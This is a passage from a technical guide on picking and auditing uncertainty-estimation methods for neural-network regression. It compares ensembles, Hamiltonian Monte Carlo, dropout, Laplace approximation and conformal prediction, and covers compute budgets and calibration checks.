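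Ensembles of five are common, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond that. Five is a reasonable size for the mean prediction, but the variance of five outputs has a relative error of about 71% as an estimate of the variance across all possible members. With 20 members, the error falls to 32%. An engineer who needs the epistemic variance at a single input, rather than an average score over thousands of inputs, should train more than five.

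### A procedure for choosing

The steps below start with the most faithful method and move to a faster one only when time requires it.

1. **Time one gradient over the full training set.** Four No-U-Turn chains of 1,100 iterations need at most 4.5 million gradients. At a millisecond each, that is 75 minutes of computation, while at the stress network's 0.8 seconds it is 42 days. If the total is hours, run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and check R-hat on the predictions. The small regression results of Izmailov and colleagues and the matched problem of Yao and colleagues support this choice.

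2. **If that takes too long, price a microcanonical ensemble.** At 120,000 gradients per chain, a network with a gradient time of 0.1 seconds needs a little over three hours per chain. The six datasets of Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues support this step, but only for small networks and only through test scores. If even this is too slow, train a deep ensemble, which the two regression studies favour over dropout.

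3. **Find out whether predictions will fall in gaps or outside the data.** If they will, the experiments of Foong and colleagues are reason enough not to rely on a single run of dropout or Bayes by Backprop. Use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a matching Gaussian process or, for small networks, linearised Laplace. Pooling runs from different seeds doesn't always help, so first leave out one known group of data, train again and see whether the band covers it.

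4. **Decide whether the job needs a ranking or an interval.** To choose which predictions a person should inspect, only the order of the uncertainties matters, and a sparsification curve tests it. The results on road images favour an ensemble here. An interval must also include the noise and have the right width, which takes held-out data.

5. **Count the passes that each prediction allows.** With time for a hundred, any of the methods will do. With time for five or ten, use an ensemble. With time for one or two, use Bayesian regression on the last layer, or the single-pass form of dropout if the network already has dropout and predictions stay within the training range.

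For step 4, rescaling the variance is one way to correct the width. Another is conformal prediction, which Gillis and Trappenberg recommend as a complement to any of these methods. It guarantees coverage without assuming that errors are normal. With 99 held-out points, for example, the multiplier r is the 95th smallest ratio of absolute error to predicted standard deviation. The interval ŷ ± r × (predicted standard deviation) then contains a new outcome at least 95% of the time, averaged over inputs. Coverage can still be lower for particular kinds of input. The guarantee also requires new points to come from the same source as the held-out ones, so it fails in a gap in the data.

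### Auditing the fast method on a small problem

When the full problem is too large for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a smaller version is often feasible. Staber and Da Veiga's set-up is a reasonable template. They used networks of 2,651 to 20,501 weights, training sets of around 100 points, and three chains of 200 iterations, half of them burn-in. Each iteration took 10,000 leapfrog steps, for a total of 6 million gradient evaluations across the three chains, and they chose step sizes that kept the acceptance rate above 80%.

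The small version should keep the real inputs, including any gaps, but use a few hundred rows and a narrower network. Both methods need the same prior and noise variance, which the methods in the stress study did not share. The comparison is the ratio of the epistemic standard deviation from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to that from the fast method at each test input, taken separately for inputs near the data, in gaps and outside the range. The same ratio between one Hamiltonian chain and the others gives a baseline.

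It is better to compare methods by their predictions than by their weights. For most of the methods Staber and Da Veiga tested, the distance from the reference in weight space grew with the learning rate, while the distance in predictions often shrank. It is also better to use several training sets than one. Staber and Da Veiga found that coverage measured on a single training set varied so much that a stochastic-gradient sampler could look well calibrated by chance. With real data, they suggest resampling the original training set to create new ones.

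The results of a small audit may not hold for a large network. As a network widens, the exact posterior's predictions converge if the prior variance shrinks to match, but those of dropout at a fixed rate and of mean-field networks may not. The fast method is therefore worth training at, say, 50, 200 and 800 hidden units. If its uncertainty band keeps changing, its agreement with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at 50 units is weak evidence about the full-size network, and the matching Gaussian process is the better reference.

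The next step depends on the pattern of the ratios. A ratio of about 2 everywhere means the band has the right shape but the wrong size, which can be corrected using held-out data. A ratio near 1 at the data and 10 in the gap, the pattern that Foong and colleagues found for dropout and mean-field networks, means a different method is needed.
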